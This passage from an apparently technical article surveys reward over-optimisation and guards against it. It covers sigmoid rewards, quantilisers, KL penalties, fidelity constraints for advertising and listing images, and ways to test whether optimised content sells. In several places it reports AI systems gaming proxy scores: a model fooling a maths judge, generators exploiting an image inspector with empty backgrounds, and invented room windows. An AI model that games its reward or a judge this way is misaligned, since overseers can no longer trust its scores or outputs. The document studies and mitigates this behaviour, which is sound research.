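| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping the score to a band worked no better than leaving it unclipped, and the answers became 3.4 times as long as the starting model's. This is probably because the band's upper limit rises with the running mean as the model learns to score higher.

The sigmoid version compares each answer with one from the reference model:

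$$r' = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference answer, according to the reward model. Increasing the lead from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while increasing it from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. Training therefore starts quickly, and the incentive to raise the score fades as scores become extreme, where Fu and colleagues consider reward models least reliable. A curve that started slowly and then saturated abruptly did worse.

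A bounded score also makes the KL penalty more dependable. If $r'$ lies between 0 and 1, a model that maximises the penalised objective can make no output more than $\exp(1/\beta)$ times as likely as before, or about 55 times at $\beta=0.25$. An unbounded score has no such limit, and Kwa and colleagues showed that the KL penalty fails when the errors in such a score are very large.

Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid mainly made training more stable, lengthening the period in which it could stop safely, and did little to improve the best model reached during training. It helped less with a base model that had not collapsed. A small human check confirmed the automated judge's results. Two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, against 68.5% for the judge used in that experiment.

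A sigmoid might do nothing for the host's analyst. Predicted log occupancy differs by a few hundredths between two pictures of one room, and a sigmoid is almost linear over that range, so the analyst would have to scale up the score first. A sigmoid also has no effect on best-of-N selection, because it never changes which candidate ranks highest. A squared term does change the ranking, so it works with every method.

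Group comparison, the method behind Flow-GRPO, weakens the effect of a sigmoid because its rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain after saturation. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with group comparison. They attribute this to its lack of a critic, but the rescaling may also contribute. A hard ceiling still works after rescaling when every score in a group exceeds it, because the capped scores are then equal.

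### A threshold for each reward

A ceiling has to go somewhere, and the best place is the point at which the true outcome stops rising. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 to find that point by experiment and hold the score there. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. The developer first trains without any KL penalty, plots the proxy score against a trusted "gold" score, and notes the proxy value $\theta$ where the gold score peaks. A second training run then looks for the model closest to the reference model whose average proxy score reaches $\theta$:

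$$\min_p\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] \ge \theta.$$

A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the condition by rising while the average score is too low and falling once it is high enough. For any fixed $\lambda$, the solution is $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(\lambda r(x))$ up to scaling. This is the penalised optimum with $\beta=1/\lambda$, so the method chooses $\beta$ automatically. For example, a reference model might make glossy pictures 10% of the time, with glossy pictures scoring one point more than plain ones. Raising the average score by 0.2 then increases the share of glossy pictures to 30%, with $\lambda=1.35$.

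Finding $\theta$ requires a trusted measure of the true outcome. The host's analyst would need real bookings at several levels of optimisation, and the right value could change with a new image model. The condition also applies only to the average, so a few extreme outputs can make up for many ordinary ones.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) maximises one main reward while requiring each secondary reward to reach its own minimum. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets similar minimums when the trained model generates text, on the hypothesis that an answer only has to be good enough on attributes such as harmlessness. In support, it reports that GPT-4 judged about 90% of answers with harmlessness scores above −12 to be harmless.

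These minimums on the secondary rewards stop the main reward from crowding them out, which a weighted sum does not guarantee. However, they don't reward improvement beyond the threshold, and the roughly one in ten answers that pass it but are still harmful count the same as the harmless ones that pass. They also don't cap the main reward. If that reward is predicted demand, the generator can still over-optimise it in ways the secondary rewards don't detect.

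### Drawing from the top fraction

A quantiliser leaves the score as it is and changes how the generator uses it. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015). The announcement's example is a system that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Instead of taking the option with the highest score, a quantiliser ranks the options and draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference distribution:

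$$p_q(x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{ref}}(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $q=1$ this is the reference model, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes ordinary maximisation. The analyst could approximate $q=0.1$ by generating 100 versions of the room and picking one at random from the ten with the highest predicted occupancy.

A quantiliser makes no picture more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the reference model, so expected harm of any kind is at most $1/q$ times the reference model's. In the earlier example, where one picture in 100 has an invented window and the score rates those pictures highest, drawing from the top tenth ($q=0.1$) produces an invented window 10% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-100. With $q=0.01$, every picture would have an invented window, so $q$ has to be well above the share of bad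 outputs the analyst expects.

*When to use quantilization* discusses Taylor's proof that a quantiliser achieves the highest average score when no output may become more than $t$ times as likely as before. The best strategy gives the top-scoring output $t$ times its old probability, then does the same for the next one down, until the probabilities sum to 1. That happens after the top $1/t$ of the original distribution, so the result is a quantiliser with $q=1/t$.

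In the earlier example where quality and error contribute equally to the score, drawing from the top tenth gives an expected true quality of 1.24, almost the same as the 1.25 from best-of-16. It makes any picture at most 10 times as likely as before, compared with 16 times for best-of-16. However, harder selection gives higher quality when the errors are harmless noise, with best-of-1,000 reaching 2.29.

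*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea in a small simulated grid. A few goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. The quantilising agent received a similar observed reward and a much higher true reward, though its results varied more. The agent's best threshold depended on the number of goal tiles, which a designer would not normally know.

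*Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where a random choice is very likely safe. It objects that somebody has to supply a trusted heap, which here means a trusted starting distribution. An image model that already adds windows to a tenth of dark bedrooms does not provide one, because those pictures could fill the whole top tenth. Photos retouched by human editors might be a better starting distribution, but the analyst would then need a generator that reproduces it closely.

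Image models generate a picture over many denoising steps. If the analyst applied a quantiliser with $q=0.5$ at each of ten steps, a finished picture could become up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as before. The limit is meaningful only if the analyst applies it to whole pictures.

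## Fidelity constraints

A fidelity constraint compares the output with a reference, such as the room that a picture advertises. Peaked scores and quantilisers make no such comparison. The constraint's usefulness depends on the choice of reference.

### What an output can be faithful to

A host's guests care about the room itself, but software has no access to it, so every automatic check relies on a substitute, such as an existing photo or a list of amenities. For a headline or sales pitch, the substitute is a source text, usually the article or product specification. Developers often use the reference model instead, because they can always estimate how far training has moved the generator from it.

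These standards can conflict. A KL penalty does little to discourage adding a window that the room lacks if the reference model often adds one, but it discourages an accurate picture of an unusual room, such as a houseboat cabin with a round bed, that the reference model would almost never generate.

### Pasting the product back

The most direct way to keep a product accurate is to stop the generator from drawing it. In JD.com's advertising system, Chen and colleagues start from a photo of the product on a transparent background and a mask $M$ that marks where the product is. At each denoising step, software puts the product back:

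$$x_t \leftarrow (1-M)\otimes x_t + M\otimes x_o,$$

where $x_t$ is the unfinished picture, $x_o$ is the product photo and $\otimes$ multiplies element by element. The generator fills in only the surroundings.

Pasting preserves the product's pixels, but the image can still misrepresent the product. In an earlier JD.com project, *Towards Reliable Advertising Image Generation Using Human Feedback*, Du, Feng and colleagues collected human labels for more than a million images made this way. The faults included products that floated in the air, a massage chair that looked smaller than a cabinet, and backgrounds that appeared to give a product legs or a pedestal, which shoppers would then expect to receive.

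Fidelity is harder to enforce for rooms than for products, because the whole room is for sale. The analyst could mask the walls, floor and windows and let the generator change only the bedspread and the lamps. This would prevent invented windows, but also most of the extra brightness that a demand formula might reward.

### Weights and thresholds

A softer method scores how similar the new picture is to the original and adds that score to the predicted demand. The relative weight on the two can determine which picture scores higher. Suppose candidate A has a photo part of 0.31 in the Airbnb demand formula and a similarity of 0.210, while candidate B has 0.30 and 0.225. With a weight $\eta$ on demand, A scores higher when $0.01\,\eta > 0.015$, that is, when $\eta > 1.5$.

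Feng and Xie advise sellers who have sales data to choose the $\eta$ that maximises predicted demand while keeping fidelity on a validation sample acceptable. They also state that a higher $\eta$ yields higher-demand images. If so, the advice amounts to raising $\eta$ until fidelity falls to the lowest acceptable level, so the choice of that level determines $\eta$. They do not suggest a figure for it. Their published fidelity scores for Airbnb range from 0.206 to 0.268, but nothing links these scores to what a guest would notice on arrival.

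A threshold can also enter training directly, as it does for secondary rewards. The developer maximises the score subject to a minimum average fidelity $f_{\min}$, using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_p\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] - f_{\min}\big).$$

Training adjusts $\lambda$ until average fidelity reaches the required minimum. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best generator is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp\!\big((r(x)+\lambda f(x))/\beta\big)$, so $\lambda$ acts as a weight on fidelity.

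Suppose the reference model embellishes the room in 10% of its pictures, an embellished picture scores one point more than a faithful one, and fidelity is 1 for faithful pictures and 0 for embellished ones. At $\beta=0.25$, the share of embellished pictures is 86% with no weight on fidelity, 45% with $\lambda=0.5$ and 10% with $\lambda=1$. Requiring an average fidelity of 0.95 gives $\lambda=1.19$ and a share of 5%. If the analyst refits the formula and the lead of embellished pictures grows to 1.5 points, the share rises to 45% with $\lambda$ fixed at 1. Under the 0.95 requirement, $\lambda$ rises to 1.69 and the share stays at 5%.

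One picture in twenty is still false in this example, because the condition applies to the average. An analyst using best-of-N can be stricter by discarding every candidate that fails the check before ranking the rest.

### JD.com's training run

Chen and colleagues ran the best-documented test of a guard in a system optimised for clicks. They trained only the prompt model, because tuning the image generator had changed the pictures much less. The prompt model is a multimodal language model that uses the product photo and details to describe a background, which the generator then draws around the pasted product.

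Training made five passes over 32,000 products. For each product, the prompt model wrote two descriptions, and the generator made an image from each. The click reward model, which was right on 58.6% of test pairs, predicted which image would get more clicks, and the two descriptions then formed a training pair for DPO.

The researchers generated images for 1,000 random products and asked experienced advertising staff to judge whether the backgrounds still suited the products. The staff rejected images with the wrong scale (such as a washing machine beside an oversized detergent bottle), the wrong scene (such as a winter coat on a tropical beach), or clashing colours. The share of images that passed fell from 84.2% before the click training to 59.7% after five passes of plain DPO, which is lower than the 75.3% for the same language model before any e-commerce training.

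Chen and colleagues describe how a prompt model can learn to use a background for products it doesn't suit. Sporty backgrounds may well raise clicks for running shoes, and the model then starts to write them for cosmetics too. DPO compares two descriptions for one product, so a description that does well for many products becomes more likely for every product.

Their remedy, product-centric preference optimisation, reverses the comparison. It keeps the winning description $y^+$ and changes the product:

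$$L = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{p(y^+\mid I,C)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid I,C)} - \beta\ln\frac{p(y^+\mid \hat I,\hat C)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid \hat I,\hat C)}\right).$$

Here $I$ and $C$ are the product's photo and text, and $\hat I$ and $\hat C$ are a corrupted version of the pair, made by either masking 75% of the photo or swapping in text from another product. The total loss is the sum of this term and the ordinary DPO loss, weighted equally.

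Suppose $\beta=1$ and the prompt model writes a description of a dusty running track. If training makes this description ten times as likely for every product, the two logarithms are equal and the loss stays at $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If training makes it ten times as likely for the shoe but leaves its probability unchanged for the spoiled input, the loss falls to about 0.10. The prompt model therefore lowers its loss only when the description depends on the product.

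With this term, the match rate after five passes was 79.8%, so the guard prevented about four-fifths of the decline. Masking and text swapping each helped less alone than together.

However, the loss does not test whether $y^+$ suits the product. If the reward model picks the running track for a lipstick, the extra term ties the running track more closely to that lipstick. The method presumably works because the prompt model already wrote mostly sensible descriptions, and dependence on the product keeps them that way.

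### What happened to real clicks

The team then showed shoppers images from the systems for a week, across 44 product categories and more than 10 million showings. The table gives the gain in click-through rate over the prompt model before click training.

| Category | Plain DPO | With the product-matching loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Beauty | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Fashion | 3.2% | 7.6% |
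| Home appliances | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| Digital | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Computers | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Chen and colleagues published no error margins. Sampling error on the overall gap of 1.7 points would be about 0.45 points if five systems shared the showings equally and 5% of showings led to a click. If only 1% did, the error would be about one point, making the gap much less certain. Individual categories had far fewer showings, so the reversal in Digital may be due to chance. The choice of reward model mattered more than the guard, since training on two earlier click predictors gave gains of only 3.9% and 3.7%.

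Advertising professionals had also checked that product and background matched in the images shown. Shoppers should therefore have seen few of plain DPO's mismatches, so the comparison does not measure the harm those would have done. It also leaves out the extra images that plain DPO has to generate. At the measured match rates, plain DPO needs about 1.7 attempts per usable image and the guarded version about 1.25.

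The constraint was able to raise the true outcome because the prompt model was optimising a weak estimate of it. An exact optimiser of the true outcome could only lose from an extra restriction. Suppose the reward model predicts a 10% gain from a generic sporty background that actually causes a 2% loss, and an 8% gain from a fitting background that actually brings 6%. Ruling out the generic background lowers the predicted gain but raises the real one. A constraint helps in this way when the outputs it excludes are the ones whose scores are too high.

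The host's window is different because a bright but false picture of it may attract more bookings, so a guard against such pictures could lower bookings at first. The benefit would come later, as fewer guest complaints, which a one-week click test cannot detect.

### Over-optimising the guard

A fidelity score is an estimate, and training can exploit it. Du and colleagues trained an automatic inspector on their human labels to estimate whether a finished image is fit to use. Its inputs are the product photo, the finished image, a depth map, an outline of the most prominent object and the product's caption. On 1,000 test images, about 86% of those it accepted were acceptable.

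The inspector first served as a filter, with images regenerated until one passed. When the generator was then trained on the inspector's verdict alone, 99.8% of images passed, but their backgrounds became plain and repetitive. Empty backgrounds pass because they contain no scale errors or stray legs.

A KL penalty reduced this damage poorly, because stronger penalties sharply cut the share of usable images. Du and colleagues instead penalised changes in the prompt's influence on the image, which they measured as the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the prompt. The penalty applies to any shift in this difference from the original model's. With this penalty, 85.5% of images passed and staff found them about as attractive as before.

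Training on the inspector raised the share of images it rated usable from 56.4% to 85.5%, a gain of 29 points. The share that human annotators rated usable rose by only 16 points, from 70.1% to 86.3%, so the training apparently raised the inspector's ratings more than image quality. A guard is still necessary, because training on ImageReward, a general preference score, without any guard left only 31.5% of images usable by the inspector's count.

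This gives the host a reason to keep a check out of training. When one candidate in 100 had an invented window, best-of-16 selection chose such a candidate about 15% of the time. Filtering the candidates first with a detector that misses one invented window in ten reduces that to about 1.6%. A generator trained against the same detector could learn to draw the kind of window the detector misses.

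### Does a KL penalty help?

When fidelity is measured against the reference model, the usual constraint is a KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, for a suitable weight, this penalty is equivalent to a cap on how far the generator may move from the reference model. Training still maximises the same faulty score within the cap. The paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage without correcting the score.

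Gao and colleagues tested several penalty weights in their 2022 experiments on language models. True quality depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty did not improve quality at a given distance. It made the model settle closer to the starting point, much as stopping the run early would have done. They cautioned that the result might be sensitive to training settings.

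*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reported much the same. An 8-billion-parameter language model was trained against a weaker judge, and the results were graded by a stronger one. Weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all led to similar exploitation of the weaker judge.

A penalty can even do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies rewards that software can check, which a model may earn with a right answer or with a trick. In one setting, training without a strong penalty was already reducing the share of tricks. Raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only when the original model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach.

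Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose dropping the penalty. They argue that exploits are often sharp peaks in the score, where a slight change of wording makes a wrong answer score highly. A real difference in quality should not depend on such details. Their objective therefore penalises steepness:

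$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy score of the model with parameters $\phi$. Training then favours regions where small changes to the parameters barely alter the score. In their experiments this beat a KL penalty on summaries judged by GPT and stopped a small model from fooling a judge of its mathematics. The theory covers only sharp errors, as they acknowledge, and does not rule out a broad region that the score overrates. Invented windows probably form a broad region. A bedroom with a false window scores well whether the window is slightly larger, smaller or further left.

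### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues show in theory that whether a KL penalty fails completely depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Their argument uses a score whose average is zero under the reference model. If a new model leaves nearly all outputs unchanged but, with a small probability $\alpha = 10/t$, produces one that scores above $t$, the average score rises by about 10, however large $t$ is. The KL divergence from the reference model is roughly $\alpha\ln(\alpha/q)$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability of scoring above $t$. The table compares a heavy tail, $q=t^{-3}$, with an exponential one, $q=e^{-t}$.

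| Threshold $t$ | Share of extreme outputs | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the generator can gain the same 10 points with almost no KL divergence. If the extreme scores are errors, 99.999% of its outputs are the same as before and the rest are worthless, so quality does not improve. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that the common practice of adjusting the KL weight to hold the divergence at a target would help. They prove, however, that if the tails are lighter and the error is independent of true quality, weakening the penalty lets quality grow without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

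They then examined two open reward models for text, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only 0.026 points, a very small gain for so large a divergence. Heavy tails are therefore probably not what causes over-optimisation in today's reward models, though future ones may differ. Errors in real reward models are also unlikely to be independent of quality, so the reassuring theorem does not apply to them.

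The host's formula is safe from this particular failure, because its photo part can never exceed 0.322.

### Measuring drift in the picture

Adjusting the starting noise of a single picture does not change the generator, so a constraint on the KL divergence between generators cannot limit how far the picture drifts. Zhai and colleagues proved that limiting how far the noise moves does not keep the picture close to the original either. Their method, MIRA, instead penalises drift in the image distribution.

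The penalty is an approximation to the KL divergence between the pictures from the adjusted noise and those from the original noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sigma_t^2\Big(\|s(x_t\mid z_0)\|^2 - \|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2\Big)\right],$$

where $z_0$ is the original noise, $z$ the adjusted noise, $\sigma_t$ the noise level at step $t$, and $s$ the generator's estimate of the direction towards more likely pictures. After each round, the analyst moves $z$ to raise the score minus $\beta$ times this quantity.

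The clearest demonstration used darkness as the score. DNO, the standard noise-adjusting method, produced almost black images that left out the white cat in the prompt, while MIRA kept the cat. With an aesthetic score as the target, 100 participants preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in only 55.75% on the stronger SDXL. On SDXL-Turbo, they preferred MIRA's images to ReNO's in 63.35% of comparisons.

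MIRA's drift stayed near zero, but this is weak evidence because it was measured with the same approximation that MIRA penalises. An independent measure of the distance between sets of images is more convincing. It gave a distance of 0.063 between MIRA's pictures and 900 from the original model, and 0.281 for DNO. Zhai and colleagues leave open how tight the approximation is. The penalty weight $\beta$ mattered here too, since a small value allowed exploitation and a large one hardly improved the score. In a test with equal computing time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's aesthetic pictures to those from simple best-of-50 only 53% of the time. Best-of-50 needed less than a third of the memory, so the analyst loses little by using it for mild goals.

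### Penalising only the doubtful pictures

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that a KL penalty also holds back pictures that deserve their high scores. Their method applies the penalty only to pictures whose scores are doubtful. It takes the share of the other pictures in a batch that a picture beats on the training score, then subtracts the average share that the picture beats on two general image scores. When the training score is text accuracy, for example, a picture that beats 95% of the others on that score but an average of 30% on the general scores gets 0.65 and counts as doubtful. Penalising roughly the 10% of pictures with the largest differences was enough in their experiments.

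The method also replaces the reference model with the current generator from time to time, and gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from the others in their group. It no longer divides by the standard deviation, a step that magnifies tiny score differences. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained either on text accuracy or on GenEval. HPSv3 is a human preference score not used in training, and variety is the average difference between pictures for one prompt.

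| Training reward | Version | Score on that reward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| | No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| | KL penalty on all pictures | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| | No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| | KL penalty on all pictures | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
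| | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

An ordinary KL penalty clearly protected quality here but slowed progress on the target. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues. The runs were matched on number of steps, not on distance from the original model, so an unpenalised run that stopped earlier might have done as well. GARDO kept nearly all of the gain on the target and most of the quality, although on GenEval its HPSv3 score ended below those of the untrained model and the plain penalty. Two of the scores that He and colleagues list as unseen are used to decide which pictures are doubtful, so they are weaker checks than HPSv3.

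Replacing the reference model can reduce accuracy because drift before each replacement is no longer penalised. If the odds of an invented window double between replacements, they grow 32-fold over five rounds, raising the share of outputs with one from 1% to 24%. The gate might catch this if false windows lowered the general scores, but they probably raise them.

### Similar, with a new window

Similarity to the original listing photo seems closer to what the host needs than distance from the reference model. But Feng and Xie instructed the models to add two pictures, a carpet, pillows and flowers to every room, though the real rooms may not contain them. The Utility-Aware Generator got the highest fidelity score, 0.225, while following this instruction. Feng and Xie treat such edits as moderate refinements that keep the listing credible, and the photo would not mislead guests if the host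 then bought the items.

A single similarity score also reflects how much an edit changes the image overall, rather than how much the change matters to a guest. Adding a window might alter only a twentieth of the image, while warming the light alters every pixel. The warmer light could therefore lower the score more, even though it deceives hardly anyone. A similarity threshold high enough to exclude the window might also exclude the harmless edit.

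As a better check, the analyst could give a vision-language model both photos and have it list doors, windows, views and furniture that appear only in the new one. This would still miss things, and it would not catch anything false that was already in the original photo.

### Guards for text

A text guard does not always use the written source that it could check against. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, treat clickbait as too much of an otherwise legitimate technique, such as withholding a detail to create curiosity. Their system changes the probability of each next word $y$ as a language model writes:

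$$\ln p(y) = \ln p_{\text{LLM}}(y) + \lambda_{\text{pos}}S_{\text{pos}} - \lambda_{\text{neg}}S_{\text{cb}} + \text{constant}.$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ measures the use of the wanted techniques, and $S_{\text{cb}}$ is the estimated probability that the headline so far is clickbait. Editors can change both weights without retraining.

The clickbait scorer was trained on Reuters headlines and exaggerated versions written by GPT-4o-mini. It told the two apart almost perfectly in testing, perhaps partly because it recognised GPT-4o-mini's style. The researchers set $\lambda_{\text{neg}}=1$. Since $S_{\text{cb}}$ lies between 0 and 1, the penalty is fairly mild and can reduce the odds of one word relative to another by at most a factor of 2.7.

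The evidence consists of five example rewrites, with no data on readers or clicks. One source headline was about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract. Without the guard, the rewrite was a question about what lay behind the investment. With the guard, it was "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The guarded version omits the amount and hints at a burden on taxpayers that the source doesn't mention. Aperstein and colleagues describe the guarded headlines as more faithful to the source, but neither scorer compares a headline with its source. A guard for the host's description would have to check each claimed feature against the list of amenities.

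### Human review and disclosure

Human review remains the most flexible check on fidelity. JD.com's reviewers can compare an image with the full product record, and the company also labels AI-generated images. A platform's reviewer of room photos can compare a new image only with the old photo, while the host knows the room but benefits from a flattering picture.

Disclosure lets customers compare an altered image with the original. California's AB 723, in force since January 2026, requires real estate agents who advertise property for sale with digitally altered images to state that the images are altered and give access to the originals. The law covers changes to things like furniture, walls and the view through a window, but not ordinary adjustments to light, colour or cropping. Because it concerns sales, it does not seem to apply to hosts who rent out rooms by the night.

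## Testing whether optimised content sells better

A photo can pass every fidelity check without increasing bookings. The easiest way to test whether optimised content sells better is to recompute the score that guided the generator, but this gives the weakest evidence. Scores not used in the optimisation give somewhat stronger evidence. Language models that act as customers give better evidence, and surveys of real people give better evidence still. The strongest evidence comes from randomised tests in which real customers click, book or buy.

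### Scores as tests

Feng and Xie use the fitted demand function for their main comparison. Their generator ranks its candidates partly by the same function, so a high demand score shows at most that the ranking worked. Much of the generator's lead also comes from the similarity term.

Real click rates can mislead in a similar way when the same clicks are used both to pick the photos and to evaluate them. *OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbnb system that chooses a listing's cover from the photos its host has uploaded. An offline analysis widened the pool of candidate photos by 51% and gave each listing the click rate of its best-performing photo. The resulting click rate was 38% higher than with the hosts' current covers. When the system chose covers for real visitors to the home page, clicks rose by 1.5%. Part of the gap arises because the system cannot always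 find the best photo. Another part probably arises because the highest recorded click rate is often partly due to chance.

Held-out scores avoid this circularity, but they may have little to do with sales. General image scores, for example, barely correlated with likes.

### Simulated customers

A language model can also stand in for customers, as in El and Zou's experiments, where a small test with people roughly agreed with the simulation. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when such a simulation can replace an experiment. It is enough that a correction learned from past experiments turns the model's predictions into what people would do, even if the model itself does not behave like people.

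Let $Y$ be a customer's response, $Y^*$ the model's prediction and $X$ background information, such as a headline's length. The correction is the average human response at each prediction,

$$\mu(x,y^*) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x,\, Y^*=y^*].$$

The estimated effect of a new version is the average of $\mu$ over the predictions for that version, minus the average for the old one. This gives the right answer under two conditions:

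- Surrogacy: for a given prediction and background, the version a customer saw has no further bearing on the response.
- Comparability: predictions relate to human responses in the same way in the new experiment as in the old ones, and the new predictions fall within the old range.

A generator trained against simulated customers probably violates both. Suppose editors' headlines with a predicted click rate of 2% get 2% on average. A generator that searches for high predictions will find many headlines that the model overrates, so its headlines with a predicted rate of 2% might get only 1.5%. A correction learned from editors' headlines would not account for this gap.

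Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and they averaged the answers. Averaging matters because random variation between answers pulls the estimate towards zero. With a linear correction, the share of the true effect that remains is

$$R = \frac{V}{V+\sigma^2/K},$$

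where $V$ is the variance of the model's average prediction across versions with the same background, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between repeated answers and $K$ is the number of answers. If $V$ and $\sigma^2$ are equal, one answer recovers half the effect and ten recover 91%.

| Estimate | Effect of a question on click rate (percentage points) | Share of the effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
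| Uncorrected predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear correction | −0.056 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |

Persson and colleagues conclude that the last two methods close the gap, meaning that the remaining difference is within sampling error, but the estimates recover only about two-thirds of the effect. Upworthy is also close to a best case, as Spotify notes in its summary of the work, because headlines resemble one another and language models have trained on a lot of text about what makes headlines engaging. Nobody can check either condition for an untested kind of content.

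*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) replayed 67 past Amazon tests of marketing designs using 1,000 simulated customers per test, each modelled on a real participant. The simulation got the direction of the effect right about 70% of the time, but its estimates were several times too large. Its launch decisions matched the real ones in 41% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing.

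Hut and Masoero then corrected the simulated customers using data on how their real counterparts had behaved before each test. Across 16 experiments, this cut the squared error about 77-fold. Most real effects were small, however, so always predicting no effect would also have produced a small error. The correction preserves the order of the predictions, so it can shrink an estimate but will seldom change its direction. Raw predictions were too small in one study and too large in the other, so no single correction factor will work for both.

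Simulations may still help to discard weak candidates before a live test. Persson and colleagues also recommend a small pilot with people. A pilot is more useful when launching the wrong content would be costly and when the content differs more from anything tested before.

### Correcting the prediction with live clicks

An adaptive test uses the prediction only as a starting guess. In the Upworthy tests that *LOLA* uses, random guessing finds the best headline 33% of the time, and a fine-tuned open language model finds it 47% of the time. LOLA treats the model's predicted click rate $\hat p$ as if it came from $n_a$ earlier showings. After a headline has had $c$ clicks in $n$ real showings, with $t$ showings for all headlines together, the method calculates two optimistic estimates,

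$$U_1=\frac{c}{n}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}},\qquad U_2=\frac{c+n_a\hat p}{n+n_a}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n+n_a}},$$

and keeps the lower one. The next reader sees the headline for which this number is highest. The square-root terms favour headlines with few showings, so that each gets a fair trial. Developers choose $\alpha$ and $n_a$ using past tests.

Suppose the prediction is 2%, the true rate is 1% and $n_a$ is 1,000. After 1,000 real showings with 10 clicks, the observed rate is 1%, but the average that includes the prediction is still 1.5%. With enough showings, the estimate based on real clicks alone becomes the lower one, so an inflated prediction cannot keep a weak headline in front of readers for long. A prediction that is too low holds a good headline back for longer. *LOLA* accepts this because a test has only one best headline and several weaker ones. Using the lower estimate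 also suits optimised content, where overrating is the main danger.

LOLA got 8 to 9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test followed by showing the winner when there were few readers, and 4 to 5% more when there were many. These figures come from replaying Upworthy's records, not from a live site. LOLA corrects only errors about the outcome it counts, so if a false window in the host's photo attracts clicks, an adaptive test on clicks will send more traffic to that photo.

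### Surveys

Feng and Xie tested the Utility-Aware Generator in two online surveys. In the first, they recruited 118 people, excluded two, and showed each participant six Amazon products. For each product, participants saw the original photo and four edited versions, and chose the version they would be most likely to buy. In the second, participants rated edited photos of Airbnb rooms on 7-point scales.

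| Model | Amazon: times chosen | Amazon: realism | Airbnb: realism | Airbnb: willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 154 | 4.54 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| OpenAI | 143 | 4.64 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| Flux | 59 | 4.03 | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| Utility-Aware Generator | 256 | 5.12 | 5.26 | 5.04 |

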